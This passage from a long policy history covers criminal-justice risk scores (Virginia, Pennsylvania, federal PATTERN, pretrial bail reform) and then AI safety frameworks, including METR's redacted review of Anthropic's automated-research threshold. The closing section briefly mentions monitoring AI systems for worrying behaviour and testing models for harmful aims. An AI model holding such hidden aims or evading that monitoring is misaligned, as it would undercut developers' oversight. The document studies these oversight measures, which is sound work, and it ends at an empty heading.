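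Ho also found that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for leniency, compared with about 26% when the judge incarcerated them anyway. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges may have rejected the recommendation because they knew something worrying about the person, so the second group may have been riskier from the start. Ho's finding on race is similar to the one from the responsive courts. Judges were less likely to grant the recommended alternative to Black defendants than to similar white defendants.

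### A tool for longer sentences

Virginia's experience with a second tool casts further doubt on whether a legislature can steer judges with a score. In 1999 the General Assembly asked for a tool to identify the sex offenders most likely to commit another sexual or violent crime. Since July 2001, a high score has raised the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on how high it is, while a low score has left the recommendation unchanged.

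This tool could only recommend harsher sentences. After its adoption, however, people convicted of rape became five percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could point to it as a second opinion. Several judges had told them that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. Albright gives a similar explanation for the leniency in Kentucky.

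In the year to June 2025, 61 people convicted of rape or similar offences scored high enough to raise the top of their sentencing range. The commission's report shows that judges gave none of them a sentence in the added part of the range.

### Virginia after two decades

The nonviolent tool lost influence soon after it was introduced. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and then shrank, often until the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk people who were diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by the late 2010s. In one statewide survey, half of the judges said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. One judge told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018)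 cites a survey in which 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool.

In a new study in 2010–2012, the commission found that separate tools for drug offenders and for larceny and fraud offenders predicted better than a single one. It also dropped employment and marital status from the revised tools. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the revision changed incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending.

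In the year to June 2025, the commission received 4,225 scored cases. The tools recommended an alternative in 49% of them, nearly twice the share that the original cut-off was meant to select, and judges granted one in 49.3% of those. About 24% of the people scored therefore received an alternative that the tool had recommended. That is close to the 25% target, but about a third of the alternatives included a jail term in place of prison, and judges would have diverted some of these people without any tool.

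The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission also reports that judges concurred with the guidelines in 88% of scored cases. The commission counts a judge as concurring whether the judge accepts the recommended alternative or imposes the ordinary prison term, so the figure can't show whether the tool influences judges.

### Pennsylvania's decade of concessions

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature required a risk tool for sentencing, and the state's sentencing commission took nearly ten years to adopt one. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) traces that process and asks judges what they thought of the tool.

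The commission held public hearings from 2017 to 2019 and received more than 100 submissions, nearly all hostile. The American Civil Liberties Union, academics and community groups argued that the tool would reproduce racial bias in the criminal justice system. Probation officers objected to the extra work. Commission staff told Pruss they had no choice because the law required a tool, even though nobody publicly supported one.

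The commission responded by removing the most controversial parts one at a time. An early version predicted new arrests, which critics said reflected racial profiling by the police, so the commission switched to predicting new convictions. That version also showed the judge a defendant's score and where it fell among other people's scores, and the commission removed both.

In 2019 a team at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool and recommended four more changes. The commission accepted two: it raised the cut-off for high risk and abandoned a separate violent-crime scale that produced too many false positives. It did not accept the other two, which were to drop the high-risk category as too inaccurate and to stop counting gender. The team also projected how court practice would change if judges always followed the tool, but did not examine whether they would.

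The tool that courts began using in July 2020 gives a defendant 0 to 18 points based on age, gender, earlier convictions, the type of offence and any juvenile record. A person under 21 gets five points for age and a person over 49 gets none. The software sorts defendants into three categories, but the judge sees only a small text box on the sentencing form.

| Category | Text the judge sees |
|---|---|
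| Low risk | "Additional Information" |
| Typical risk | "NA" |
| High risk | "Additional Information" |

The label "Additional Information" is a recommendation that the judge order a presentence report, usually from the probation department, on the theory that the report may show the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative to prison. The people most and least likely to reoffend get the same label. The tool affects a sentence only if the judge notices the box, orders a report he or she wouldn't otherwise have ordered, and finds something in it that justifies a different sentence.

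### Why Pennsylvania judges ignored it

Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 of them in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had led them to order a report. Use among all judges may be even lower, because those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most. The commission's own analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

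The judges most often said the tool was useless, which was fair. They already had settled habits, such as ordering a report after every trial or almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, and in Philadelphia and Allegheny, the state's two most populous counties, a report mostly contained what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and for a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence, that wait could be worse than the punishment. One judge refused to leave a person in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so."

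Many judges were barely aware of the tool. One telephoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county used it. Others believed it displayed a score or that they had to do something to generate the result. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Pruss suspects a wider problem with judicial education, after finding that one judge was attending an online training session during their interview.

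The tool calculated a number for each defendant, but the final version did not show it to judges and instead advised them to find out more about the person. It recommended no sentence, and judges could ignore it without penalty. About half of the judges complained that the tool ignored a defendant's humanity by turning a person into a number. Some defended their discretion, including one who said that voters had elected "a judge, not a robot." They also said that experienced judges predict better than a formula, much as parole boards had argued decades earlier.

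These general objections therefore explain less than the judges' practical ones. Most of the judges followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than a risk score does, and a narrow majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. In some counties, the probation department's reports already included a much more detailed assessment from Ohio, which a self-described "cheerleader" for risk tools preferred.

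More than half of the judges wanted information the state's tool did not provide. Some asked for the risk category or an explanation of the calculation, and others wanted to know which sentences reduce reoffending. The commission had removed the score in response to the hearings. It made each concession to address a serious criticism, but together the concessions left judges with almost nothing to use. Hannah Sassaman, an organizer who had fought the tool, still considered the result a win because the final version would do much less damage.

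Pruss, who discloses taking part in activism against such technology, argues that the failure supports abolishing risk tools and spending the money elsewhere. The evidence from Pennsylvania supports a narrower conclusion, because the state never tried giving judges a clear score along with an alternative they wanted to use. The case against spending ten years on this tool is much stronger, because it met the legislature's requirement but, as far as the commission's own figures show, had no other effect.

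### PATTERN and early release

A federal prisoner's score matters whether or not officials with discretion find it useful. The First Step Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in December 2018, required a risk and needs assessment system for everyone in federal prison. According to *Predicting Recidivism*, from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, the institute's consultants created the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN).

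Prisoners without a disqualifying offence earn ten days of credit toward early release for every 30 days in which they successfully take part in approved programmes or activities. They earn another five days if PATTERN rates them as minimum or low risk and their risk has not increased over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 days of participation, a prisoner would earn 180 days with the extra credit and 120 without it.

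PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, with one for general reoffending and one for violence in each case. The general scales predict any new arrest, except for most traffic offences, or any return to federal prison within three years of release. The violence scales predict an arrest for a violent crime. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) gives the ranges for each category. The percentages are for people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, based on their last assessment.

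| Scale | Minimum | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | −22 to 5 (10.2%) | 6 to 39 (41.8%) | 40 to 54 (24.4%) | 55 to 109 (23.6%) |
| Men, violent | −11 to 7 (15.5%) | 8 to 24 (38.9%) | 25 to 31 (16.7%) | 32 to 71 (28.9%) |
| Women, general | −27 to 7 (28.2%) | 8 to 38 (53.0%) | 39 to 52 (12.3%) | 53 to 102 (6.5%) |
| Women, violent | −11 to 1 (46.9%) | 2 to 11 (45.6%) | 12 to 17 (6.5%) | 18 to 30 (1.1%) |

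A prisoner has to be in one of the two lower categories on both scales to qualify for the extra credit. On the general scale alone, 52% of the men and 81% of the women were in those categories. Separate scales for men and women make sense because women reoffend less often. Within three years, 31.4% of the women and 46.8% of the men had returned to prison or been arrested again.

Some PATTERN items cover a person's past, such as criminal history and earlier violence or escapes. Others cover what the person has done in prison, including disciplinary reports, education, drug treatment, work programmes and payments to victims, so the score can change after admission. Members of the federal parole board had complained in the 1970s that nothing a prisoner did after admission could change a proposed risk score. Under PATTERN, the share of men in the two lower categories of the general scale rose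 from 42% at their first assessment to 52% at their last.

Getting older accounts for only part of that improvement. The reviewers found that people whose category had fallen were the least likely to reoffend, and those whose category had risen were the most likely. This shows that changes in score help predict reoffending. It doesn't show that the programmes reduced crime, because people who have already decided to change may be more likely to finish a course.

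### What the required reviews revealed

The First Step Act requires the Justice Department to review and validate the system every year and publish the results. The first version of PATTERN appeared in July 2019. The department revised it after public comment and released version 1.2 in January 2020, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons began scoring everyone in its custody. A year later, the first required review reported discrepancies in how the developers had scored, coded and defined the items.

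The bureau corrected the scoring mistakes on its forms, but this interim version kept the old weights, which the developers had calculated from the faulty data. The department wanted outside experts and the attorney general to consider the method before it changed the weights. Version 1.3, with weights recalculated from corrected data, replaced the interim version in April 2022, about 15 months after the review disclosed the errors. Until then, people already in prison had ratings based on weights the department knew were unsound.

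The tool was still useful despite the errors. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the corrected version, and the fourth review, published in August 2024, gives 0.745 to 0.776. These are among the highest AUCs of any tool described so far, and far above Virginia's.

The reviews also found that, even after the data were corrected, PATTERN's general scales overstated the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people. People in these groups were less likely to reoffend than white people of the same sex with the same score. If a Black man and a white man both score 42, just inside the medium category, both lose the extra credit, although the Black man is less likely to be arrested after release. Uneven policing could make the true overstatement larger.

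The reviewers repeated the analysis on the data behind the original tool and found much the same results, so neither the coding mistakes nor the new version had caused them. When the attorney general adopted version 1.3, the department also moved the cut-offs on the general scales, which reduced the racial impact. But moving a cut-off only changes which risk category people are placed in, and people of different races with the same score still have different chances of reoffending.

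None of these findings led the Justice Department to withdraw PATTERN. The First Step Act requires a risk assessment system, so the department could correct the tool or build another but could not stop scoring people. Pennsylvania's commission had a similar obligation, but Congress went further and required regular evidence about the tool's accuracy and racial neutrality. The department had to publish its own mistakes within about a year of starting to use PATTERN, while Wisconsin used COMPAS for years without a local validation.

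The reviewers, Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research institute RTI International, are not fully independent, because they work under contract to the National Institute of Justice, whose consultants developed the tool. They have still reported the racial differences repeatedly. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn also published a test of the tool in an academic journal, under the title *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (2025).

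A more serious limitation is the age of the evidence. The 2024 review needed three years of outcomes, so it studied people who had left prison by September 2019, before the bureau began using PATTERN. The reviewers later calculated these people's scores from old records. People in that group had no reason to finish a course to earn First Step Act credits. Prisoners now do, and completing a course may be a weaker predictor of a person's future if almost everybody wants the credit. Only data on later groups can show whether the tool still predicts as well now that prisoners know how the score affects them.

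The department hopes that predicting convictions instead of arrests, as Pennsylvania's tool and Virginia's nonviolent tools do, will reduce the racial differences. In September 2023 the Federal Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build the necessary records. In August 2024 the National Institute of Justice did not know when the records would be ready.

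## Reformers who withdrew their support, 2017 to 2026

While Congress was making a risk score compulsory in federal prisons, many of the people who had asked for scores in bail courts were turning against them. They wanted to end money bail, and in 2017 a score looked like the best replacement. That May, the National Association for Public Defense and four other groups of defence lawyers wrote in their *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that they "strongly endorse and call for the use of validated pretrial risk assessment" everywhere in the country. Two months later, Senators Kamala Harris, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the Pretrial Integrity and Safety Act, which Congress did not pass. It would have offered states grants to replace money bail with individual risk assessments.

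The lawyers complained that money bail fell hardest on Black and Hispanic people. Courts released Black defendants on recognizance less often than white defendants and set higher bail for Black defendants. The lawyers' endorsement of the scores carried weight because their own clients would be subject to them.

Their evidence for the tools was weaker. They pointed out that Washington, D.C., released 90% of arrestees without a financial bond, but nobody there stays in jail for lack of money, and that rule would probably produce a high release rate with or without a score. In Multnomah County, Oregon, the share of Black youths released at the first screening rose from 44% to 51% after the county began using a tool, but this is weak evidence about adult bail. The lawyers also repeated the Arnold foundation's finding that Black and white defendants at the same risk level in Kentucky failed at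 nearly the same rate. Northpointe had used a similar test in its reply to ProPublica, and this kind of test does not measure differences in error rates.

The endorsement was conditional on defence lawyers helping to choose the tool and having the chance to argue against detention at a hearing. The tool also had to use only recorded facts, such as earlier convictions, and not interviews about work and family, because studies had found that interviews added nothing to the predictions once there were enough recorded facts. This last condition made the next objection harder to answer, since the scores would depend entirely on police and court records.

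### "We were wrong"

In July 2018 more than 100 organizations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, urged courts not to use risk-scoring tools in bail decisions. They warned that scores "can worsen racial disparities and allow further incarceration" (The Leadership Conference, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*). They argued that biased policing makes Black and Hispanic people look riskier than white people. They wanted to end money bail without using scores, by arresting fewer people, severely restricting detention and protecting defendants' rights at hearings.

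David Robinson of Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, said people should ask "risk of what?" The data record a missed court date the same way whether the person fled the state or overslept, so a judge who reads "high risk" may imagine a danger the tool did not measure.

The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which pays bail for poor defendants, reported that New York's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients as moderate to high risk and not recommended them for release, yet 95% of all its clients made every court date. Even if everyone who missed a date came from the 88%, at least 94% of the people with bad ratings attended every hearing. The rating clearly made the risk sound higher than it was. But the fund had chosen to pay these clients' bail, and its partners helped some of them, so they may have been more reliable than others with the same scores. The figures also don't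 show whether the clients with the worst scores missed court more often than the rest.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018) replied on 31 July that its tool did not make decisions, but gave judges information they could consider or ignore. This was a fair answer to the charge that an algorithm was sending people to jail. It also weakened the promise that had attracted reformers, because scores can't reliably reduce jail populations if judges may ignore them, as many in Kentucky had.

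In March 2019, the same five defence lawyers' groups narrowed their support for risk scores. Their updated *Joint Statement* (2019) supported a tool only where local defence lawyers and affected communities could see that it would reduce detention and racial bias. They dropped the earlier version's success stories and its finding from Kentucky, and added that courts should use scores to find the least restrictive conditions of release, "not to justify detention". They noted in a footnote that defenders in some places thought they could get a fairer system without scores.

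The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore organization, had encouraged courts to adopt risk assessment tools for years. On 7 February 2020, its staff wrote "We were wrong" in the institute's *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. They had always opposed using scores to decide who stays in jail, and now they also opposed using them to set curfews, electronic monitoring or other conditions of release.

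They objected partly on principle, writing that the tools, regardless of "their science, brand, or age", come from data that reflect structural racism. No validation study could answer this objection, because it applies to accurate and inaccurate tools alike. But it also applies to a judge who reads the defendant's criminal record, which contains the same arrests and convictions. The objection is weaker for predictions of missed court dates than for predictions of new arrests.

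Their other reason was how the tools had worked in practice. Some places that used them had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities persisted in both. The staff concluded that success had come from officials committed to jailing fewer people. This conclusion fits the contrast between Kentucky and New Jersey, and one can accept it without believing that the scores are racist. In a later report, which the Movement Alliance Project quotes, the institute described the tools as a "veneer of scientific objectivity" on "very weak guesses".

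Most professionals in the field continued to support risk scores. NAPSA (2020), the pretrial agencies' association, reaffirmed its support the same month and argued that scores help expose bias in local bail decisions. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2022) expanded an open letter to the institute into *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, which defends the tools against charges of inaccuracy, racial bias and increased detention. Their case for the tools' benefits assumes that courts use the results.

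The bail industry welcomed the reversal. A bail bondsmen's blog reported it under the title *Pretrial Justice Institute Reverses Course, Now Opposes Use of Risk Assessments* (2020) and remarked that algorithms "were supposed to fix all the ills" of bail. Jeffrey Clayton, an advocate for the industry, adopted the civil rights argument in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible* (2020) and complained that chief justices in more than 20 states were still promoting the tools.

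### California's referendum

Californians voted on the question that November. In 2018 the legislature had passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which replaced money bail with risk assessments that judges would consult. According to KQED's *Voters reject Proposition 25 preserving cash bail in California*, the law would have released most people arrested for misdemeanors automatically and held those accused of violent crimes with no option for release. People arrested for less serious felonies could have argued for release before a judge. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25, and the law stayed on hold until the vote.

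Reformers who opposed money bail disagreed about the law. The Advancement Project, a civil rights group, supported it as a way to free people jailed only because they could not afford bail. JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020) contrasts this with the view of the Los Angeles publication KNOCK.LA, which said judges could detain people arbitrarily, the probation department would grow, and the algorithm might be racist. Upturn had already told the state's courts, in its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, that their draft rules for the new system needed substantial changes to be constitutionally defensible.

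VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* reports that the ACLU and Human Rights Watch opposed Proposition 25, as did the bail industry and the state Republican Party, which objected to the cost. EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that 56% of voters rejected the law. We can't tell from the vote how many people were rejecting algorithms, since someone who feared crime or liked money bail would have voted the same way.

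After the defeat, the tools remained in use in the parts of California that already had them, because the referendum concerned only the new mandate. The San Francisco Superior Court later had the county's probation department use the Public Safety Assessment to make release recommendations to judges before a defendant's first hearing. Senate Bill 36, a separate 2019 law that requires agencies to validate their tools, also remained in force.

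California also kept money bail. Hernández (2026), in *Some court-watchers say LA judges are setting higher bail for Latinos*, reports a La Defensa study in which average bail for Latino defendants in Los Angeles was more than 15 times that for white defendants, though with big caveats. Civil rights groups had opposed SB 10 to keep scores out of the courts, but six years later the state has both scores and money bail.

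### Compared with what?

Supporters of the tools reply that critics compare a score with an ideal system, but the real alternative is a cash bond or a judge's unaided guess. Stevenson and Cox, who are critical of the tools, grant that scores are not necessarily more problematic than judges' intuitions.

The reply is persuasive against cash bond, which sorts people partly by wealth. It would be hard to design a risk score with worse results. *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* (Whiting, 2026) reports that Vera Institute researchers put Connecticut's median bail at $50,000, ten times the figure in other states they studied. In Connecticut, 62% of people in jail awaiting trial stay longer than a month.

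A risk-scoring tool does not replace cash bond unless the law does so. Connecticut already has its own statewide tool, according to Movement Alliance Project's *National Tools*, and it restricted money bail for misdemeanors in 2017. The state still held about 3,500 people before trial in June 2026, compared with 3,600 in 2019.

The results are much closer when judges using risk tools are compared with unaided judges. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study of the grids that turn scores into recommendations, summarizes earlier research on tools in use. A few studies found that more defendants were released without money bail, but the increase varied in size and did not always last. The evidence on defendants' behavior is more limited. Some studies found no change, and others found small increases in nonviolent rearrests. Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment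 Instruments*, also saw no evidence that tools make the public less safe, and no clear evidence that they cause large and lasting reductions in jailing. The Dane County trial, which compared judges with and without a tool, found no significant difference in public safety or jailing.

Critics sometimes overstate the failures of risk scores. The Appeal's *New data suggests risk assessment tools have little impact on pretrial incarceration* reports that the pretrial jail population in Fresno County, California, rose from about 1,600 to more than 2,000 in the two years after the county adopted Virginia's tool. More arrests or slower courts could have caused the increase, and nobody knows how many people judges would have jailed without the scores.

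The reply also leaves out the civil rights groups' proposal, which was to end money bail and give a proper hearing to the few people whom prosecutors want to detain. Illinois abolished money bail in 2023. According to *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, the state's pretrial jail population in July 2025 was still below its earlier level but had rebounded considerably, and in Cook County, which includes Chicago, it was higher than before. Chicago also uses the Public Safety Assessment, so even Illinois does not show how well hearings work without scores. Its experience does suggest that a legislature can lower the jail population by ending money bail, at least for a time, and that the reduction can fade, as it did with Kentucky's scores.

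### Where scoring stopped

Iowa banned the Public Safety Assessment by law. Three counties began piloting it in January 2018, and within months Gary Worthan, a Republican who chaired a budget subcommittee in the state House, moved to end the pilot. He told Iowa Public Radio (2018) that people accused of major crimes might go free, and that legislators were "not privy to the computer program". The second complaint fits COMPAS better than the Public Safety Assessment, whose formula is published.

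Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the immediate shutdown, as Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018) describes, but decided to end the pilot on 31 December. That was too early for a study planned by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which needed four years of data, according to Iowa Public Radio. The next year the legislature put a ban in the justice budget. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* prints the text, which barred courts from using the Public Safety Assessment in release decisions from 1 July 2019 unless the legislature specifically authorized it. Judges went back to the ordinary bond system before anyone had learned whether the scores helped.

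Spokane County, Washington, spent nearly three years on its own risk assessment tool, SAFER, which had staff turnover, software glitches and trouble connecting to the state's court data. The Spokesman-Review reports that officials then replaced it with the Public Safety Assessment, which needs less information.

In Albuquerque, the court narrowed the tool's role. KOB 4's *Court ‘clarifies’ how judges use tool in pretrial detention hearings* reports the court's announcement that judges use the assessment only to set conditions of release, not to decide whether someone stays in jail until trial. The defence lawyers had asked for much the same limit in 2019 to protect their clients from detention. The district attorney, Sam Bregman, celebrated it because he believed the scores had led judges to release dangerous people.

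These cases are few compared with the number of places that still score defendants. Stevenson and Cox report that over 1,000 counties, about a third of the country's total, use risk scores in bail and pretrial detention. Their figure comes from a database described in *National landscape* by Movement Alliance Project, the Philadelphia group (formerly the Media Mobilizing Project) where Hannah Sassaman campaigned against the tools. Much of the database's information comes from interviews in 2019, and its counts for the main national tools are minimums.

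| Tool | Places using it | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment | 5 states and 59 counties | 56.3 million |
| Ohio's pretrial tool | 5 states and 48 counties | 31.4 million |
| Virginia's pretrial tool, original version | 43 counties | 19.9 million |
| Virginia's pretrial tool, revised version | 1 state and 16 counties | 14.3 million |
| COMPAS | 11 counties | 4.3 million |

After adding state and local tools, the group estimated that more than 60% of Americans lived somewhere that used one. *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, published in The Champion, a defence lawyers' association magazine, had put the share at 25% a year or two earlier. Use was growing quickly, but the campaigners probably also searched more thoroughly.

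The count is too old to show what happened after the Pretrial Justice Institute changed its position. Newer records are incomplete, but they show no general retreat from risk assessment. Petis (2026), of the free-market R Street Institute, counted 23 states besides Hawaii that use pretrial risk assessment. Quarterly figures from the Montana Office of Court Administrator (2026) add up to 471 completed assessments in Cascade County in 2025. New Mexico has continued to test the tool that Bregman complained about, first in Albuquerque's county and then across the state, in *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*.

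### One scandal to the next

By 2025 the national debate had returned to money bail. President Trump's executive order of August 2025 told federal officials to list places that had substantially eliminated cash bail and to identify federal funds those places might lose. The order targeted release without money, and a county can comply with it while still scoring every defendant. Petis found that only three states had ended cash bail, while 33 besides Hawaii had expanded preventive detention. Risk scores are as easy to use under a law that detains more people as under one that releases more, which may be why they have survived the change in politics so well.

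The supporters of risk assessment tools have changed more than the tools have. In October 2026, the R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) urged states to require a validated tool at the earliest bail decision, have it retested regularly, and never use it as the sole basis for detention. Defence lawyers had asked for something similar in 2017. Even in Iowa, a bill introduced in January 2026 would allow pretrial risk assessment for certain defendants, though the House had only referred it to a committee (FastDemocracy, *HF 2222*, 2026).

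Officials keep returning to risk scores because they need something they can change quickly when they are accused of bad decisions. Illinois adopted Burgess's table after prisoners were found to have bought their way out, and the federal parole board adopted its grid when critics called its decisions arbitrary. A legislature can require risk scores in one session, but it takes much longer to reduce arrests, hire defence lawyers or protect judges from blame when a released person commits a crime.

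The new score then appears in the file of every case that goes wrong, including those where the judge ignored it. Civil rights groups can blame the score if jails stay full of Black defendants, and prosecutors can blame it if a released defendant kills someone. The two groups want opposite remedies, so they seldom agree on a replacement, and the court keeps the tool. This pattern fits bail better than parole. In Illinois and Washington, legislators ended the parole board's power to choose release dates, which left the scores without a purpose.

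Judges have their own reasons to keep using risk scores. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* concludes from interviews in four large courts that judges use scores strategically to manage competing pressures. Thurston County, Washington, began using the Public Safety Assessment in October 2023, more than three years after the Pretrial Justice Institute said it had been wrong to support such tools. The Chronicle's *Thurston County judges using new risk tool to inform bail decisions* notes that some of the county's judges had been facing scrutiny over their bail decisions.

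## How AI safety evaluations entered company policy and law, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, before any law required it, AI developers began writing rules for when their own models would count as dangerous. That September, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an outline for what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic adopted one the same month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. By February 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, at least eight companies had published such a policy, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

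These policies are now usually called safety frameworks. In each one, the developer names a threat, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a test result that would suggest the threat is real. The developer promises to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches that result. The early frameworks were voluntary, and a company could rewrite its own at any time.

Most of them focused on testing a model before its public release. In January 2025 METR argued that this was inadequate, because a model can be dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it. The most disputed threshold in 2026 concerns a danger of this kind.

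### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic itself decided to treat automated AI research as a threat. Its staff use Claude to help build the next Claude, and if AI systems did most of that work, their abilities might improve faster than anyone could assess them. The company's policy therefore includes a threshold for automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company's models start improving twice as fast, so that a year brings as much progress as two years did before.

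The second way requires progress at double the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, and double the pace it would now expect without that help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if the company will "observe or expect" these conditions, so it can apply before they have all been met.

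Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the methods that make use of that power. A rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that better methods normally supply 60% of a year's progress and more computing power supplies 40%. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling total progress requires methods to supply 160% of the old total, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast (1.6 / 0.6).

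Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the output of new methods grows only with the square root of labour, so the company would need the equivalent of about seven times (2.7²) as much labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten once researchers have made the easiest discoveries. These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, though Anthropic's staff have informally estimated that internal models speed them up about twelvefold.

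Anthropic also chose how to measure its progress. Its main public measure is the AECI, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The AECI is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic has also given models research tasks and asked its staff how much the models help them.

In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's report also rested largely on non-public material, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks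 from automated R&D" section*, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner explains that the company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research and regular tests of whether its models have harmful aims. It will describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders review. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

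### What METR was allowed to see

The fullest outside check on this threshold ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

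Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, estimates of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could see when each model became available to most employees. These dates are valuable because a model may be helping with research for months before the public hears of it, and some models are never released. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on the company's scores.

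METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the estimates behind that judgment.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
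| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The estimate of 1.4 is the hardest to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. METR also suggested that competitors tune their models for such tests more than Anthropic does. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

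The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its pace. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found no shortage of data or computing power that would soon slow Anthropic down.

### What Anthropic removed

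Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. The assessment reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes the forecasts for future models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the analysis of what might slow progress down is also missing. Cotra says METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are missing too.

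Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Anyone worried about a race to automate research has good reason not to want instructions published. But the information would also be very valuable to Anthropic's competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much the company withheld for safety and how much for profit. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, and they have METR's word that the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

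The terms were still better than those METR had accepted shortly before. For a smaller review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication altogether. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they changed none of their conclusions. Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, whereas the later team saw much more of the company's evidence but could publish much less of it.

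Mowshowitz thinks Congress should obtain the full assessment and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. If legislators could keep the missing evidence secret, a subpoena would let them check it without giving it to competitors.

### The August report and the November filing

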